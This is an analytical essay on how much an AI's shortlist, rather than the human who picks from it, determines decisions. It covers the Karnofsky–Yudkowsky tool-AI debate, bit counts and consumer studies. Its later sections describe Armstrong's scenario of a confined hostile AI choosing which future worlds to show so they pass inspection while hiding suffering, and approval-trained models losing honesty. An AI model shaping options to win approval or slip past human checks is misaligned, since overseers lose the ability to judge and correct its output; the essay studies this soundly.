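# Candidate Generation and Final Choice: Which Stage Does the Selecting When AI Advises and a Person Decides

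## Background: a system that proposes and a person who chooses

Advisory AI systems recommend actions and leave a person to take them. Route planners work this way, as does software that suggests films or job candidates. The program searches far more possibilities than anyone could read through and displays a few, and a person picks one. That pick may settle much less than it seems to if the search has already thrown away almost everything, though people often take comfort in it because it means a human made the decision.

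For example, a hospital ward manager asks an advisory AI for next month's staff roster. About a million possible rosters satisfy the rules on rest periods, qualifications and leave. The system shows five of them. The manager reads all five and picks the third.

The million rosters are the *option space*. The AI system that searches them is the *generator*, the five on the screen are the *shortlist*, and the manager is the *chooser*. The *criterion* is the rule or score by which the generator keeps some options and drops others. It might include a formula that the hospital approved, such as the lowest overtime bill, but it also includes any unwritten factors that affect which options are kept. For example, if the program starts from last month's roster and changes one shift at a time until its time limit runs out, resemblance to last month's roster is part of the criterion.

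### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The generator does most of the selecting" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The claim about elimination is that the generator rules out far more options than the chooser does. In the hospital, the generator drops 999,995 rosters and the manager drops four (the comparison can also be made in bits). The claim about influence is that changing the generator would change the outcome more than changing the manager would. The claim about goals is that the final roster serves the generator's criterion more than it serves the manager's own values.

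Elimination is nearly always true of a short list from a large space, but by itself it implies neither of the other claims. If the generator drew five rosters at random, it would still eliminate the other 999,995, but the claim about goals would be false because a random draw doesn't favour any kind of roster. If the final roster were better for the night staff than an average one, the likely reason would be the manager's choice, and the only other possible reason would be luck in the draw.

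Or suppose the hospital tries three competing products and each returns the same five rosters, because any sensible score puts those five on top. Switching products then changes nothing. If the five rosters also differ in ways the staff would notice, with one loading the weekends onto the newest nurses and another spreading them evenly, replacing the manager changes which roster the ward works that month. The claim about influence then fails for these three products, though it would hold if the replacement were a generator with a bizarre score. So anyone who makes the claim needs to specify which replacements they have in mind, for both the manager and the machine.

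The claim about influence can also be true when the claim about goals is false. Suppose the manager spent an afternoon telling the system what she cares about, and it searched accordingly. Another generator would have produced a much worse list, so the result depends heavily on the generator, but it still serves her values, probably better than a roster she had drawn up by hand. Good assistants do this all the time. So "the AI really decided" isn't yet a complaint. It becomes one if, for example, a vendor's program minimises the wage bill and shows five cheap rosters to a manager who would gladly have paid more for rosters with more rest.

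### Where the idea comes from

People separated proposing from choosing long before advisory AI. The economist Herbert Simon divided rational decision making into intelligence, design and choice, according to LittleSis' profile *Herb Simon (Deceased)*. The scheme comes from his book *The New Science of Management Decision*, which *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) dates to 1960. "Intelligence", used in its military sense, means noticing that a decision is due. Design means working out possible courses of action, and choice means settling on one of them. In these terms, the hospital has given the design stage to a machine and left the choice to the manager.

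Political scientists took up the question of power at about the same time. E. E. Schattschneider's 1960 book is usually cited for the sentence "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", but he had already said it in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957). He reasoned that political opponents can rarely agree on what the issue is. Whoever defines the alternatives chooses which conflicts the public will have, and each choice strengthens some groups and weakens others. He thought a modern society contained billions of potential conflicts, of which only a few ever become significant, and that one of the surest ways to check a conflict is to provide no arena for it. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, credits Schattschneider, along with Peter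 Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who wrote in 1962, with drawing attention to keeping issues off the agenda as a strategy of control.

Schattschneider asserted all three claims at once, which he could do because his agenda-setters were parties to the conflict. A roster program may have no stake in the ward. He also said at the outset that he was offering a way of looking at politics, which nobody could prove. His sentence therefore states the worry well but is not evidence that it applies to software.

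*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one model for "candidate generation" and a separate model for ranking, a division it calls classic in information retrieval. The first model reduces millions of videos to hundreds that may be relevant to the user, as del Río (2016) summarises it in lecture slides of the same title. The second model then ranks those hundreds. Both stages are part of the system that proposes, since the viewer chooses only after the ranking.

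### Karnofsky's tool

The dispute over AI itself began as a disagreement about safety. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was questioning the work of the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied how to make a smarter-than-human AI "friendly", meaning safe for humanity. In a conversation and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute, he asked why a computer that can calculate the results of different actions shouldn't just report them and leave the acting to people (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

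His model was Google Maps. The user states a destination and gets directions, along with a map that shows where they lead. If the route looks wrong, the user adds a constraint or corrects the destination and asks again. The program never drives the car. Karnofsky imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system competent in every field, working in the same way, and three days later he wrote out a sketch in code. It goes as follows:

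1. Build a utility function $U$, a score for outcomes, from what the user typed.
2. Take each action $a$ in the set $A$ of all possible actions, and predict its outcome $f(a, D)$ from a fixed body of data $D$.
3. Score that outcome. If it beats the best score so far, $a$ becomes the new leader.
4. When the loop ends, report the leader, with predictions that the user can explore.

In one line, the program reports

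$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U\big(f(a, D)\big).$$

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function $f$ needed abilities beyond those of present people and computers. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn also named the prediction function. Tallinn's other objections were largely about people removing the human from the process. For example, somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that queries the tool and carries out the answers. Neither man said much about $A$, the set of all possible actions, which Karnofsky had treated as fixed, like the data.

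A year later, Karnofsky made the proposal public in a long critique, the relevant part of which survives as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). In his terms, an "agent" calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes it. A "tool" does the same calculation but summarises the result for the user, including other actions that would also score well. He argued that since most software already separates the two steps, a programmer can simply leave out the instructions to execute. The user can then use or discard the result. Because nothing in the program rewards getting its advice accepted, it has no incentive to trick anyone.

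An agent and a tool would both find the best roster and eliminate the other 999,999, after which the agent would publish the roster and the tool would display it. Karnofsky's case rests on what the person can do afterwards and on the absence of a motive to mislead, so it does not deny the claim about elimination. The elimination is especially clear in the 2011 code, which reports a single action. A manager with that program could accept the roster, refuse it or change the request, but would have no alternatives to choose between until the 2012 version added the runners-up.

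### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He allowed that a planning system that only advises might be the right thing to build, but he attacked the impression that such a system is simple, starting with the loop.

He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check all possible routes. A standard method for such problems is A* search (pronounced "A star"). It keeps a collection of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of $g + h$. If the goal is the fastest route, $g$ is the travel time so far and $h$ is an estimate of the time remaining. As long as $h$ never overestimates, the first complete route that the search selects is the fastest. When that takes too long, a programmer can switch to weighted A*, which ranks partial routes by $g + w h$ with $w$ greater than 1. This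 favors routes that seem closer to the destination and usually means examining far fewer of them, but the result is only guaranteed to take at most $w$ times as long as the fastest route. With $w = 1.5$, the user may get a route that takes 50% longer than the fastest one. Two programs with the same map and the same definition of a good route can therefore give different advice solely because they search differently.

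Better scoring doesn't solve this problem, because finding the best answer can be hard even when judging one is easy. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a solution exactly. By his account, mathematicians still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He said that nobody at the time of writing could compute the shortest solution for all positions. For open-ended problems, he expected an AI's answer to be, at best, a product of both the utility function and "what sort of answer the AI finds easy to invent".

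In the hospital example, a computer can score a million rosters one by one, so a careful vendor could run Karnofsky's loop as written and the objection wouldn't apply. It does apply when the manager asks a broader question, such as how to cut waiting times, because no one can list every possible answer. The search procedure then becomes part of the criterion, even if nobody intended it. This is a strong point about influence, but it doesn't establish the claim about goals, because an accident of the search can push the list away from what the manager wants without pushing it toward anything else in particular.

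Yudkowsky had a second target, the innocent-looking instruction to report. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the honest answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of move sequences. And if the program scores its reports by the results they lead to, a false report can score well. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who also doubted the proposal, pressed the same point from the side of the list. In *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) he imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. One might hope for two entries, a monstrous one and a good one, and pick the second. More likely, he thinks, the list would run through one way after another of killing everyone, and the good plans might not appear on it at all. He grants that even this list would be useful, since its readers could correct the system and run it again. But the real entries would be long strings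 of technical steps, so the reader would be judging summaries, and Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. (He later developed the worry into "siren worlds", futures that a search selects for how good they look.)

Karnofsky proposed a procedure in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. The program would print its plan and answer questions about the effects, and people would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, then carry those out by other means. Yudkowsky asked which effects the program would mention. He gave the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that music matters to people would have no basis for listing the loss, and a program that listed every consequence would never finish. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software routinely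 handles this problem. He couldn't read the internal calculations of Google Maps, but he could still get what he needed from the map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and anyone would struggle to explain why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good tools for seeing why, but neither man had checked.

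Karnofsky's comparison works better than Yudkowsky allowed, but only in a limited class of cases. A driver finds out within the hour whether a route was good, and a bad one does little harm. A ward manager learns nearly as much from a month with a bad roster. When a plan's results take ten years to arrive or can't be undone, the person has only the report to judge it by.

Neither side explained how much the human step is worth. Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides to build such a system must understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He said he had thought a good deal about what is gained, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely.

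## How much each stage eliminates, counted in bits

Yudkowsky couldn't say precisely how much a person contributes by choosing from an AI's suggestions, but part of the answer is easy to count in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options. Narrowing eight rosters to one therefore takes three bits, and narrowing $N$ options to one takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

When a generator cuts $N$ options to a shortlist of $k$ and a chooser picks one of them, the total divides neatly:

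$$\log_2 N = \log_2 \frac{N}{k} + \log_2 k.$$

The first term on the right is the generator's part and the second is the chooser's. In the hospital, $N$ is 1,000,000 and $k$ is 5. The program contributes 17.6 of the 19.9 bits, or about 88%, before the manager sees anything, and she contributes the other 2.3.

Measuring elimination in bits rightly credits the manager with a larger share than counting discarded rosters does, because much of the program's lead in that count comes from going first. Suppose two independent filters each discard half of the rosters that reach them. Starting from a million rosters, the first discards 500,000 and the second discards 250,000. Reversing their order would swap these totals, even though neither filter had become stricter. Each filter contributes one bit in either order.

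Lengthening the list shifts the balance slowly, because each doubling of $k$ transfers only one bit from the generator to the chooser. With a million rosters, a list of ten leaves the generator eliminating 16.6 bits and the chooser 3.3, and even a list of 100 leaves two thirds of the elimination to the generator. The two stages eliminate equal amounts only when $N/k = k$, so $k$ must be the square root of $N$. Here that would take a list of 1,000 rosters, which no manager will read. When there are few options, a short list can be enough for an even split. If software picks five of 25 job applicants for a recruiter to choose from, the recruiter eliminates as much as the software, measured in bits.

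### Finding the right candidate takes most of the evidence

Yudkowsky had applied the same arithmetic to scientific theories several years before the argument over tools. Suppose there are 100 million hypotheses and one is true. A scientist needs about 27 bits of evidence to give the true one better than even odds. Even a test that a false hypothesis passes only once in a million tries supplies just 20 bits, so about a hundred false hypotheses would pass it along with the true one. Most of the evidence therefore goes into getting the true hypothesis onto a list short enough to think about.

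His example was Einstein. In a possibly apocryphal story, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, and he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this apparent arrogance by arguing that nobody picks the right equations out of such a large space without a great deal of evidence, so it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had enough evidence to notice them but too little to believe them. In the sequel, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky adds that scientists must decide which ideas to test before any experiment can help them, and that the ideal of science doesn't specify how.

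He calls the corresponding mistake "privileging the hypothesis". A detective with a million possible suspects and no leads makes this mistake by asking whether one particular resident committed the crime. A jury that hears only about this resident can acquit him but can't convict anybody else, and someone who reads a shortlist is in the same position.

One reader objected to the Einstein example because most theorists who feel sure of themselves are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an astronomical number of wrong theories for every right one, and that theorists don't produce nearly that many. This seems right about the odds, though it leaves open whether Einstein's own confidence came from the evidence. Other readers pointed out that very few equations were still possible once Einstein had decided to describe gravity as the curvature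 of spacetime, so the eliminating happened when he chose that framework. Similarly, a software vendor who assumes that a ward can only use its existing staff has removed every roster with an agency nurse before the program starts, so none of those rosters are among the million.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because discarding rosters takes no evidence. Even a random draw of five narrows the options by the full 17.6 bits. Finding the true theory does take evidence, since there is a fact about which theory is true.

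### Counting only the bits that lead somewhere

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a figure that a random draw can't inflate in this way. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. Someone then counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and calculates

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

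If the ward ends up with the manager's 100th favourite roster out of a million, that is 13.3 bits by her ranking. The hospital's finance office may rank the same million by cost, which would give a different figure. A roster could be the tenth cheapest, which is 16.6 bits for the finance office, but only 300,000th in the manager's ranking, which is 1.7 bits for her. Comparing rankings in this way bears directly on the claim about goals, unlike the elimination count, which is the same whoever benefits.

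Readers complained that the measure depended more on the size of the space than on anyone's skill. One compared two programming tasks, the first of which is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could write the program in a few lines. The other task is to output ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, even though the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be the harder one for someone who could only try random strings.

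That reply is fair, but it means the score doesn't measure effort or ingenuity. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in the post that people give little credit for "obvious" solutions, because they start counting from what they could have done without trying. The later review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a starting point in its general set-up, a default distribution that describes what one would expect to happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. For the ward, a sensible default might be the kind of roster a competent colleague draws up in an afternoon. Measured against that default, the program would score well below 17.6 bits.

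### How far the pick moves the result

Another measure of the manager's part is how much the rosters she ends up with differ from the ones she would get by chance. Suppose the program draws $k$ rosters at random and she always takes the one she likes best.

1. Give each roster a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of all rosters that she likes less. For a randomly drawn roster every value of $u$ is equally likely, so its probability density is 1.
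2. The best of $k$ draws falls below $u$ only if all $k$ of them do, which has probability $u^k$. The density of the best one is therefore $k u^{k-1}$.
3. To compare the two densities, take the logarithm of their ratio and average it over the rosters that she actually picks. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \ln\left(k u^{k-1}\right) du = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

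The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For five rosters, the formula gives $1.609 - 0.8 = 0.809$ nats, or 1.17 bits, which means her average roster rises from the 50th percentile of her own ranking to the 83rd.

This is only half of the 2.3 bits that the elimination count gives her. Her pick would count for the full $\log_2 5$ bits if it always came from the top fifth of the million rosters, with every roster in that fifth equally likely. But all five rosters on a random list fall outside the top fifth with probability $0.8^5$, about one time in three, and then she takes the best of the five. Telling a colleague which line of the list she chose does take 2.3 bits, but part of that message is only about where the draw put her favourite.

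We can measure the generator's work on the same scale by comparing a random pick from its lists with a random roster from the whole million. The result depends heavily on how the program fills the list.

| How the program fills a list of five | Shift from the program | Further shift from her pick |
|---|---|---|
| Random rosters from the whole million | 0 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Random rosters from the cheapest thousand | 10.0 bits | about 1.17 bits |
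| The same five rosters every time | 17.6 bits | 2.3 bits |

(The last row assumes that she would also pick the same roster every time.) In all three cases, the program eliminates 17.6 bits and the manager eliminates 2.3. These counts match the shift only when the program always returns the same list. With a random list, the manager is responsible for the entire shift, even though the program has discarded nearly everything. So whether 88% of the elimination amounts to 88% of the control depends on how the program filled the list.

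### What shoppers do

Marketing researchers have measured the two stages in people. They call the options a buyer actually weighs, rather than everything on sale, the *consideration set*. These sets are small. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, collected average sizes from product tests and earlier studies. In one database, for example, the averages were 3.9 brands for deodorant, 4.0 for coffee and 3.3 for frozen dinners, in markets with between 6 and 47 brands.

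In *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (1978), the marketing scientist John Hauser measured how much of the uncertainty about people's choices a model removes. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify what somebody chose. His method can add information in steps to show how much uncertainty each kind removes. The steps are each brand's market share, then the restrictions on each person's choice set, and finally explanatory variables.

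According to Hauser and Wernerfelt, consideration sets accounted for 78% of the uncertainty that the 1978 analysis could explain. A logit model, a standard formula that turns preference scores into probabilities of choice, accounted for the other 22%. The scores came from comparisons in which people divided a fixed number of points between two brands. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, round the result to 80% and leave out the word "explainable", and people usually repeat the result in that form.

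That word matters, as a rough calculation shows. Hauser and colleagues mention a market with 32 deodorants of which the average consumer considers four. If all the brands were equally likely, getting from 32 to four would take three bits and the final choice two, so the first stage would do 60% of the eliminating and not 78%. The measured share can be higher because the final choice gets credit only for what the logit model predicts. In a market of this size, 78% would mean that the model explained about 0.85 of the last two bits. The remainder drops out of the calculation as noise, though the buyer may have had a perfectly good reason for her choice, such as the smell. A better model of preferences would lower the 78% without any change in how people shop. (The 32 brands are only an illustration, and real market shares are far from equal.)

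The more recent *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) removes preferences from the second stage altogether. In its model, each customer has a consideration set and picks at random from the items in it that are in stock, or buys nothing if none are. The model's only parameters are the probabilities of the different sets. On real sales data, it predicted purchases about as well as more elaborate models that describe in detail how people choose. The published abstract calls this evidence of the "enormous power" of the first stage.

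The model's success is weaker evidence than it seems about where people do their choosing, because the model infers consideration sets from purchases, without asking customers what they considered. A shopper who carefully compares ten coffees every week and always buys the same one could be modeled as considering only that coffee, so her preference would be counted as consideration. The model's success shows that an analyst can describe many purchases without a detailed second stage, but it doesn't show that customers skipped that stage.

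Akchen and Mitrofanov also point out that in their model, if adding brand A to the shelf takes ten sales from brand B, then adding B to a shelf that already has A must take ten sales from A. This is because customers in the model choose at random within a set, so two brands in the same set take equally from each other. The model therefore can't represent brands that affect each other unequally. For example, a popular coffee that comes back into stock may take most of a weaker brand's customers, while the weaker brand takes hardly any of the popular one's. Akchen and Mitrofanov say that to represent such cases, how people choose within the set matters more than the sets do.

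All these results are hard to apply to advisory AI, mainly because the consumers formed their own sets. Akchen and Mitrofanov illustrate the two stages with a customer on a travel site who faces 500 hotels. She asks for three stars, a rating of at least 7 and a price between \$150 and \$200 a night, which leaves three hotels. The filters account for 7.4 bits and her final choice for 1.6, so 82% of the elimination happens in the first stage, a proportion close to the hospital's. But she controlled both stages, because she set the filters and the site only applied them.

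Hauser and colleagues describe an MIT experiment that shows how quickly people do this kind of screening. Respondents sorted 100 vehicle profiles by whether they would consider them, then explained their rules. Most (87%) took less than eight seconds per vehicle, and 76% used a simple rule. Such rough screening can have large consequences for sellers. In 2008, Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a well-known study of car dependability, but almost two thirds of Californian consumers rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's maker, without evaluating them.

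However, rough screening may eliminate nearly every option and still leave the buyer almost as well off, provided the options it keeps are reasonable. In Hauser and Wernerfelt's theory, a consumer adds another brand to her set only if the expected improvement in the best option justifies the effort of considering it. That improvement shrinks quickly as the set grows. For random draws, the best of five is on average at the 83rd percentile and the best of six at the 86th. Hauser and colleagues argue that the best of five or six reasonable cars is close in value to the best of 350.

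So the consumer studies suggest that people express a good part of their preferences while screening, and that someone who leaves the screening to a program gives up that chance to express them. The studies don't show that a machine's shortlist overrides what people want. Whether the list still reflects her preferences depends on what information the program has about them.

### What goes into the million

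The elimination count depends on how someone describes the options, because the description determines $N$, and more data cannot fix this weakness. Suppose a vendor updates the roster program so that it also sets the minute at which each coffee break starts, and every roster now comes in a thousand versions. The option space grows to a billion. The generator's part rises from 17.6 bits to 27.6 and its share from 88% to 92%, while the manager reads the same five rosters with exact break times added. Enough irrelevant detail can bring the generator's share arbitrarily close to 100%.

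Merging options has the opposite effect. If the million rosters fall into five types, each with 200,000 near-copies that no nurse could tell apart, and the list shows one of each type, there were really only five options. In that case, the program eliminated nothing anyone would care about, and the manager did all the selecting.

Eliminating absurd rosters also adds to the bit count. The million rosters already satisfy the ward's rules, but a vendor could start counting from all possible tables. In a ward with 30 nurses and a 30-day month, each nurse is on an early, late or night shift or off duty each day, which makes $4^{900}$ possible tables, or 1,800 bits. Nearly all of them are absurd, such as the one in which nobody works all month. Narrowing them to the million legal rosters takes about 1,780 bits, so the manager's 2.3 bits would be roughly a tenth of a percent of the total. That small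 share shouldn't alarm anyone, because she would have rejected the same tables herself.

What people worry about is the options that she might have wanted. Suppose that only 40 of the million rosters were ever acceptable to her and that all five on the list are among them. The elimination then has three parts:

- from 1,000,000 rosters to the 40 acceptable ones, 14.6 bits, which nobody contests;
- from 40 to the five on the list, $\log_2 8$ or 3.0 bits, by the program;
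- from five to one, 2.3 bits, by the manager.

The program does 3.0 bits of the contested elimination and the manager does 2.3, so the program's share falls from 88% to 56%. With 25 acceptable rosters, their shares would be equal, and with fewer, the manager's would be larger. This is the best objection to the 88% figure, and it's probably correct for everyday tasks with strict requirements.

But it requires knowing how many rosters were acceptable, and the manager, who has seen only five, can't tell whether there were 40 or 4,000. If there were 4,000, the program's contested part is 9.6 bits and its share is back up to 81%. A vendor can also make the contested part look small by building a disputed condition into the definition of "acceptable". For instance, it could count only rosters within a certain overtime budget, when the manager may want to decide for herself whether to spend more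 on overtime.

She could ask to see some of the discards. A small sample could reveal that the program has been throwing away a lot of good options, but it couldn't rule that out. If she looked through 200 randomly chosen rejects and wouldn't have considered any of them, up to about 1.5% of the discards could still be acceptable, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 15,000 rosters, which would put the program's contested part at 11.6 bits. Ruling out more than 40 acceptable rosters in this way would take a sample of about 75,000.

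However one counts the million, the manager's single pick from five options can't contribute more than 2.3 bits, no matter how clear her values are or how carefully she reads, though asking for another list can add more. This limit is the same whether the program works for her or against her. Suppose she has twelve wishes, from fair weekends to no split shifts, and half of all rosters satisfy each one, independently of the others. About one roster in 4,096 satisfies all twelve, so a random list of five would include such a roster about once in 800 attempts. If she regularly finds one on her list, the program must be selecting for what she wants, or for something that goes along with it. If she never does, choosing better from the list won't help, and she has to change what the program selects for.

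## Whose criterion shapes the shortlist

A search for the wrong thing can leave a chooser worse off than no search, and a simple model shows when this happens. Suppose a generator searches 10,000 options, each with a score $G$ on the generator's criterion and a value $H$ to the chooser. Across the pool, $G$ and $H$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is $r$. The generator shows the five options with the highest $G$, and the chooser takes the one with the highest $H$.

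1. The top five of 10,000 normal draws average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Whichever option she takes will therefore score about 3.5 on $G$.
2. $G$ predicts part of $H$, namely $rG$. The rest is independent of $G$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The five listed options therefore average $3.5r$ on $H$ and scatter around that average by about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.
3. The best of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so her pick averages

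$$H \approx 3.5r + 1.16\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Average value of her pick to her |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.16 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.31 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −1.2 |

(The formula ignores the small differences in $G$ among the five. At $r = 1$ she would simply take the top one, which averages 3.85.)

Choosing from five options drawn at random would give her 1.16 whatever the correlation, so the search helps her only when $r$ is positive. At $r = 0$, the outcome is 3.5 standard deviations above the pool's average on the generator's criterion and 1.16 above it on hers, and the 1.16 comes entirely from her own pick. When $r$ is below about −0.31, she does worse than if she had taken one option at random from the pool, even though she picks the best one on her list.

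A more thorough search can make her result better or worse, depending on the correlation. With a million options instead of 10,000, the top five average 4.6 on $G$. Her result improves from 2.8 to 3.3 at $r = 0.5$ but falls from −1.2 to −1.8 at $r = −0.6$. The break-even correlation also moves closer to zero as the pool grows, from about −0.5 for 100 options to −0.31 for 10,000 and −0.25 for a million, so a milder conflict is enough to hurt her.

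Negative correlations occur in ordinary cases. For example, a program may minimise the wage bill when the manager wants more rest, and the rosters with the most rest tend to need more staff. How much this matters depends on how different the options are to her. If she would be nearly as happy with any roster in the pool, a loss of 1.2 standard deviations is small.

A correlation can also be below 1 when the program and the person want the same thing but make different mistakes. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, studied this case with a doctor who has to label a medical record. An algorithm ranks $n$ labels and shows its top $k$, and the doctor picks the one she thinks most likely. In their main model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $e^{-\phi d}$, where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order and $\phi$ measures accuracy.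 They prove that if the algorithm shows two labels, and it and the doctor are equally accurate and make independent errors, together they find the right label more often than either would alone.

The gain can be small. If there are three labels and each additional wrongly ordered pair halves a ranking's probability, the doctor and the algorithm are each right 57% of the time alone and 60% of the time together. Donahue and colleagues find that the advantage disappears and the combination does worse if the algorithm's ranking influences the doctor's. Still, their result shows that a machine's shortlist can improve a decision even when the machine is no better at the task than the person.

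### When the criterion is the chooser's approval

The two-score model assumes that $G$ and $H$ are related in the same way at the top of the pool as in the middle. That is doubtful if the generator selects for whatever the chooser will approve of. What people approve of is usually decent evidence of what is good for them, but Stuart Armstrong argued that a powerful enough search would separate the two. His argument goes as follows:

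1. People have confined a superintelligent AI that secretly wishes them harm. It may only design possible future worlds and show them, each with a plan for bringing it about. It has to be honest in all of this, and the plan for any world that people approve will work. The AI's only freedom is in which worlds it shows.
2. People inspect each world using everything they have, including their values, their methods for following up a suspicion and any clever checks they can think of. All of this together is still much simpler than a whole future.
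3. There is therefore room for a world that passes every check and is full of suffering where nobody looks. Armstrong calls this a *siren world*.
4. The hostile designer turns out to be unnecessary. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds, so a neutral program that searched all of them for the one that best passes inspection could find one too.
5. Nor does anything terrible need hiding. A search that rewards passing inspection favours worlds that put everything into passing it, which Armstrong calls *marketing worlds*. These may be poor in every other respect.

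To illustrate the last step, Armstrong compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets. Whoever controls the puppets can make them do and appear to feel anything, while the happy people have no reason to keep announcing that they are happy, so the puppets will score higher on any measure of visible happiness. Adding an automated check before the human inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass the check and also win over the inspector.

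The argument depends most on the second premise. That premise fails for a staff roster, since the manager can read every shift and very little could go unnoticed. It becomes stronger for larger options, and a ten-year hospital plan has many more consequences than its readers could trace. The argument also needs a search strong enough to find options whose consequences people would miss, and Armstrong was writing about a search through all possible futures.

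His remedies all weaken the search. One is *satisficing*, which means choosing at random among the worlds that meet a standard of acceptability. Siren and marketing worlds would meet it too, but he expects merely acceptable worlds to outnumber them greatly. Another is to draw a limited number of worlds at random and take the best. A thousand would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably no good world either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. The third is to consider only the worlds that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity. That leaves $2^{25}$ worlds, or about 33.6 million. He thinks so few are unlikely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection. They are also more likely to include an acceptable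 world than the same number drawn at random, because people chose the decisions for their importance.

One reader objected that a smaller search doesn't change the proportions. If one in a thousand acceptable-looking worlds is a siren world, the first acceptable-looking world a search finds has a one in a thousand chance of being a siren world, however many worlds the search covers. Armstrong replied that he meant a search that takes the top-ranked world, and a siren world always ranks top if the sample contains one. The risk therefore depends on whether the sample contains any. Suppose one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of $10^{101}$ worlds would contain about ten acceptable ones and have about a one in $10^{19}$ chance of containing a siren or marketing world.

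The reader accepted this as a clarification but still saw a gap. The world that looks best probably isn't the best world, but it doesn't follow that it is worse than a random world that looks acceptable. If appearance and value are unrelated among the acceptable worlds (the two-score model at $r = 0$), the best-looking one is on average as good as a random one. Armstrong's argument needs a negative correlation between appearance and value among the options that already look excellent. He expects one because appearances use up resources, just as a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples.

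The reader is right that the argument needs this extra premise. The premise is plausible where looking good and being good compete for the same money or effort, but much less plausible where the easiest way to look good is to be good. The reader also noticed that the 25 decisions may work for a reason unrelated to the size of the search. People would help bring about the worlds these decisions lead to, so human values have already influenced which worlds are in the pool.

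### Where a language model's criterion comes from

A hospital can ask its vendor for the formula in the roster program, but a language model asked for five hotels usually has no such formula. Which hotels it lists depends on the wording of the request, its training and any instructions from the company that runs it.

The user controls only the request, and people are not very good at putting their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written descriptions of their preferences, used as prompts, with choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted as well as a written prompt. The gap was widest among people whose choices showed more Allais patterns, which violate the standard theory of choice under risk, for example because a sure thing is especially appealing. People also misjudged which method worked better for them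 and often chose the less accurate one. A manager who writes a careful paragraph about fair rosters may therefore give the program less information than if she chose between a few old rosters.

The AI has to fill in whatever the request leaves open. In an example from *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The user means economics journals, but the AI interprets the phrase more broadly and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. Even an AI that is excellent at judging which papers are interesting can recommend one the user meant to exclude.

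Training adds preferences that nobody requested. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses recommenders built on the same architecture as today's language models. It attributes two biases to the model itself: popularity bias, a lean towards items that are already popular, and positional bias, in which an item's place in a sequence affects its chances. It also raises the concern that AI agents are beginning to shape their own training data, which could let such a lean reinforce itself. A lean towards popular items probably helps someone with ordinary tastes, but someone who wants a quiet hotel that nobody has heard of may be in the lower half of the table above.

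Developers also train models on what people approve of, which is the closest thing in practice to Armstrong's search for whatever passes inspection. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing 20 different people, compared pairs of messages, picked one from each and gave reasons. One training method used the messages that most of these personas picked. The other also trained each model to predict the personas' reasons.

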